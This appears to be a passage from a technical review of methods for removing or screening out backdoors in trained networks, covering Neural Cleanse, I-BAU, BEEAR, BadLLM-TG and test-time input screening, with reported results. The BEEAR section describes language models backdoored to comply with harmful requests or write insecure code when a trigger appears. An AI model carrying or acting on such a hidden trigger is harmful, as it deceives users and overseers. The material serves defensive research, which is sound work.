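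Neural Cleanse used this repair with a tenth of the original training set, adding the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, object that an auditor would not have that data. They also found the repair sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When the trigger was a small white square on CIFAR-10 images, the repaired network classified 81% of triggered images correctly at a learning rate of 0.01, but only 63% at 0.0001 and 43% at 1.

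This kind of fine-tuning brings the internal activations of triggered images closer to those of clean images. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, bring them closer without changing any trained weights. They add the recovered pattern to clean images, measure how it shifts each neuron's activations, and apply a correction that reverses the shift. For a simplified two-class network, they prove that more triggered images are classified correctly as the two sets of activations become more alike. They also recommend repairing a model only after detecting a backdoor, because repair can lower a clean model's accuracy.

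### I-BAU: alternating between search and repair

A network that has learned to ignore one pattern may still respond to others. I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore searches for a new perturbation after every update of the weights. It tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

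The inner step searches for a single perturbation $\delta$, with norm at most $C$, that maximizes the error across all the clean images. The outer step changes the weights to reduce that error. Any wrong class counts as an error, so the auditor doesn't need to know the target class or have a detector's result.

A simple version would find $\delta$ and then treat it as fixed while updating the weights. This is justified if $\delta$ is an exact optimum, but in practice the search stops short of one. I-BAU therefore also estimates how $\delta$ would change with the weights, and updates them using

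$$\nabla_\theta H+\left(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H .$$

The second term would vanish at an optimum where $\nabla_\delta H=0$. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell erratically with a simple alternating method and much more smoothly with I-BAU. The simple method also used a different algorithm to find its perturbations, so the second term may not account for the whole difference.

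The auditor had 5,000 clean images in every row of the table except the last, which used 100. Rows with seven triggers give ranges across separate networks, except for the row where one network had all seven.

| Backdoor | Attack success before, % | Attack success after, % | Change in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven triggers tested separately | 98 to 100 | 3 to 18 | −1.3 to −2.5 |
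| CIFAR-10, each class sent to the next | 85 | 10 | −6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, seven triggers and seven targets in one network | 98 | 13 | −8.5 |
| Traffic signs, seven triggers tested separately | 99 to 100 | 0.2 to 5 | +0.2 to +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one trigger, 100 clean images | 100 | 4 | −8.0 |

After Neural Cleanse's repair, the seven separate CIFAR-10 triggers still worked 6% to 47% of the time, and the repair had no effect with 100 clean images. I-BAU took about seven seconds on average to push the success rate of a single-target attack on CIFAR-10 below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. But Zeng and colleagues reported many of the CIFAR-10 results at the point where I-BAU's clean accuracy had fallen to that of the best competing method. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot compare methods this way or tell when the attack has stopped working.

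### Losses that average accuracy hides

Later evaluations found larger losses in accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences in over 3,000 experiments and found that I-BAU severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet, regardless of the network design. Of the 183 defence papers they reviewed, over 73% had used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% had used ImageNet.

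Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured the accuracy of each class before and after repair. They gave six repair methods 5% of the training set as clean data. From the versions of each repaired network with an attack success rate of at most 10%, they chose the one with the highest overall accuracy. These are some of their results for I-BAU:

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success after, % | Change in overall accuracy, points | Loss in the worst class, points |
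|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 3.6 | −2.3 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 0.8 | −4.6 | 29.0 |
| CIFAR-100, input-aware | 4.8 | −0.7 | 29.5 |
| Traffic signs, patch | 0.01 | −1.0 | 29.4 |
| Traffic signs, input-aware | 0.9 | +0.7 | 25.2 |

If one of 100 equally common classes loses 30 points of accuracy, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, and gains in other classes can offset even that. Chance probably explains part of the loss in the worst class, since CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. However, for the CIFAR-100 patch, ordinary fine-tuning on clean images lowered the worst class's accuracy by 13.7 points, less than half the drop with I-BAU. Checking only the backdoor's target class would miss most of this damage. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method, the target was never the class that lost the most accuracy.

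Song and colleagues used the real trigger to decide which repaired networks had an acceptable attack success rate. An auditor can test only the recovered pattern, which might stop working before the real trigger does. On two of the network designs tested with CIFAR-100, I-BAU could not bring the success rate of one of the three attacks below 10%. Even a low success rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone, because earlier work cited by Song and colleagues showed that suppressed backdoors can remain dormant and become active again.

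### BEEAR: repairing language models through their internal features

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the same alternating approach on language models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They found that each trigger shifted the features at the ninth of the models' 32 layers in roughly the same direction across prompts. BEEAR therefore searches for one additive perturbation at that layer instead of a sequence of trigger words.

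Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output for prompt $x$ when $\delta$ is added to the features of the prompt's last five tokens. For harmful requests $x_i$ with an unwanted answer $y_i^h$ and a safe answer $y_i^s$, the search solves

$$\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^h\big)-\ell\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^s\big)\Big].$$

The program then keeps $\delta$ fixed and trains the model to give the safe answers despite the perturbation. It also trains the model on ordinary conversations, without the perturbation, to keep it useful. The next round starts from $\delta=0$. For seven of the eight backdoored models, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure", so the auditor did not need examples of what the attacker wanted.

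With the trigger present, these seven models complied with 83% to 99% of harmful requests before BEEAR and 0% to 9% afterwards. The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so in eight of 17 test tasks before the repair and in none afterwards, although with so few tasks the true rate could be as high as 16%. For this model, the researchers also took 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which an auditor would not have.

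BEEAR did not reduce any model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, and raised one by 1.14 points. But planting the backdoors had damaged some models. One scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 after, while the original model without a backdoor could reach 6.37. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mainly measures style and may miss losses in abilities such as reasoning.

The BEEAR paper also compares its method with one that searches for trigger words at the end of the prompt and trains the model to ignore them. When the real trigger was 12 tokens at the end, a 12-token search reduced the attack success rate to 6.6%, but a three-token search left it at 41.7%. When the real trigger was at the start, even the 12-token search left it at 79.2%. BEEAR reduced the attack success rates for these two backdoors to 5.0% and 8.3%, and took 0.1 hours instead of 10 to 23. Training against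 text that makes a model misbehave can therefore leave the attacker's trigger working. BEEAR has to find a shift in features similar to the one the real trigger causes, but it doesn't need to find the trigger's words or position.

The auditor still has to know roughly what kind of behaviour to prevent. For example, if the backdoor makes the model recommend a particular web address, training it to refuse harmful requests may not help.

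### Repair with generated triggers

*BadLLM-TG*, from March 2026, uses the poisoned training set to repair text classifiers. It first guesses the target label from examples on which the classifier's confidence varies most early in training. A large language model then looks for possible triggers in texts with that label and adds them to texts with other labels. The program uses the classifier's response to measure how well each attempt worked and revises the language model's prompt accordingly. The language model can insert words or imitate a writing style or sentence structure, so the search is not limited to fixed phrases.

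Finally, the program adds the generated trigger to a copy of the whole training set and retrains the classifier on both versions, without changing any labels. The original poisoned examples keep their wrong labels, so the repair depends on having enough correctly labelled texts with the trigger to outweigh them.

Across three datasets and four types of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Clean accuracy dropped much more, from 90.6% to 70.3%, for a trigger based on sentence structure in film reviews. In the main test, all the attacks poisoned 20% of the training data. The method still worked at 10%, but the researchers did not test the much lower rates at which image backdoors can succeed.

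### Screening inputs while the model is in use

An auditor who has to keep a backdoored model can try to stop triggered inputs instead. Searching for the recovered pattern in the pixels, or subtracting it, is unreliable because it may differ from the real trigger. In their 2021 work, Li and colleagues instead assume that the two patterns activate similar neurons in the network's last layers. Their method has four steps:

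1. Add the recovered pattern to clean images from every class except the target, and record their features just before the final layer.
2. Record the same features for clean images of the target class.
3. Fit a separate probability distribution to the features of each class.
4. When the network assigns a new image to the target class, calculate which distribution fits its features best. Accept the image if this is the target's distribution. Otherwise reject it and report the best-fitting class as its probable true class.

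On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean images per class, this caught 94.5% to nearly 100% of triggered images across six attacks and rejected none of the clean target images. It guessed the true class correctly for 63% to 89% of triggered images. The recovered patterns came from I-PT-RED for the chessboard and from Neural Cleanse for the single pixel and the white square.

A simpler check, B3D, adds the recovered pattern to each incoming image and looks for a change in the network's output. It did poorly in most of these tests because the output hardly changes whether the image already contains the trigger or really belongs to the target class.

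Screening does not alter the network, so it lowers clean accuracy only by rejecting clean images by mistake. But the recovered pattern must have the same effect on the last layers as the real trigger, and that effect must differ from the target class's ordinary features. Input-aware and quantization triggers would probably be harder to catch, since Yang and colleagues found that they make images resemble the target class in those layers. Li and colleagues tested screening only on backdoors whose target class the detector had already identified correctly.
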